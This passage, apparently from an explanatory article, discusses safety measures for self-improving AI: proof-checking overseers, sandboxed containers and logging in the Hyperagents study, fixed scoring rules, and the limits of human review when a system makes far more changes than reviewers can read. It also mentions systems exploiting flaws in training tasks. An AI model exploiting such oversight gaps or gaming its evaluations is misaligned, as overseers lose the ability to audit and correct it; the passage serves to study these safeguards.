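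Removing the obstacle carelessly creates another problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but can choose the day. If it trusts its successors completely, it can leave the button to tomorrow's agent, which can leave it to the next day's, and so on, so no agent ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this "procrastination paradox" and some partial ways around Löb's theorem, but offer no complete solution.

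An overseer can check each of the successor's actions instead of trusting them all in advance. The successor submits each action with a proof that it is safe, and a small program checks the proof line by line before allowing the action. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a simple checker can supervise a far more capable system. The checker must stay in place, however, and the successor must be unable to act without it. Someone also has to define "safe" in terms that still apply if the successor replaces its concepts, as in an ontological crisis.

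In practice, most self-improving systems rely on tests rather than proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a new version of itself based on its score on a set of tasks. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out gaining confidence this way, but good scores are evidence mainly about tasks similar to those tested.

### Proposals for open-ended systems

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People run an open-ended search because they want results they couldn't have specified, and a limit strict enough to exclude every bad surprise may exclude the good ones too. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth and colleagues, 2025) argues that such systems are hard to predict and keep aligned because they continue to change, and calls for safeguards before deployment.

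The tension between control and open-ended search is weaker if the limits apply to what a system can affect rather than what it can generate. An open-ended search for aircraft designs can explore freely in a simulator as long as nobody builds a design before engineers have checked it. Exploration is harder to separate from its effects when the system can learn only from the real world, as in drug research, or when its products are programs that other people will run.

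*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite even the part of itself that proposes improvements. The researchers used safeguards that did not require them to predict what the system would write. They ran its code in sealed containers with no general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computing power. They also logged every tool call and code change, and kept the final test tasks hidden from the agents.

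They also stopped the system from changing how its versions were scored and, in the main experiments, how it chose which version to build on. They give safety as one reason, and acknowledge that these fixed parts limit how far the system can modify itself. In a side experiment, they let it rewrite the rule for choosing versions. The average score was 0.491, compared with 0.532 for the human-designed rule. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment gave no evidence that keeping the rule under human control had reduced the system's performance.

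Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can exploit flaws in its training tasks even when the test tasks are hidden from it. They recommend varied evaluations that people renew regularly, separate measures, and human oversight. They also warn that a self-improving system may change faster than people can audit it, and that their current safeguards may become impractical as systems grow more capable.

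Suppose a system makes 200 changes to itself in a day and its reviewers can read only 20. If they choose at random, they have a 10% chance of reading any particular harmful change. They could limit the system to 20 changes a day, but it would lose most of its speed. Or they could let it make all 200 inside the container and read only the changes in the version they want to release. But that version may combine changes from hundreds of earlier versions, so the reviewers may still have far too much to read.
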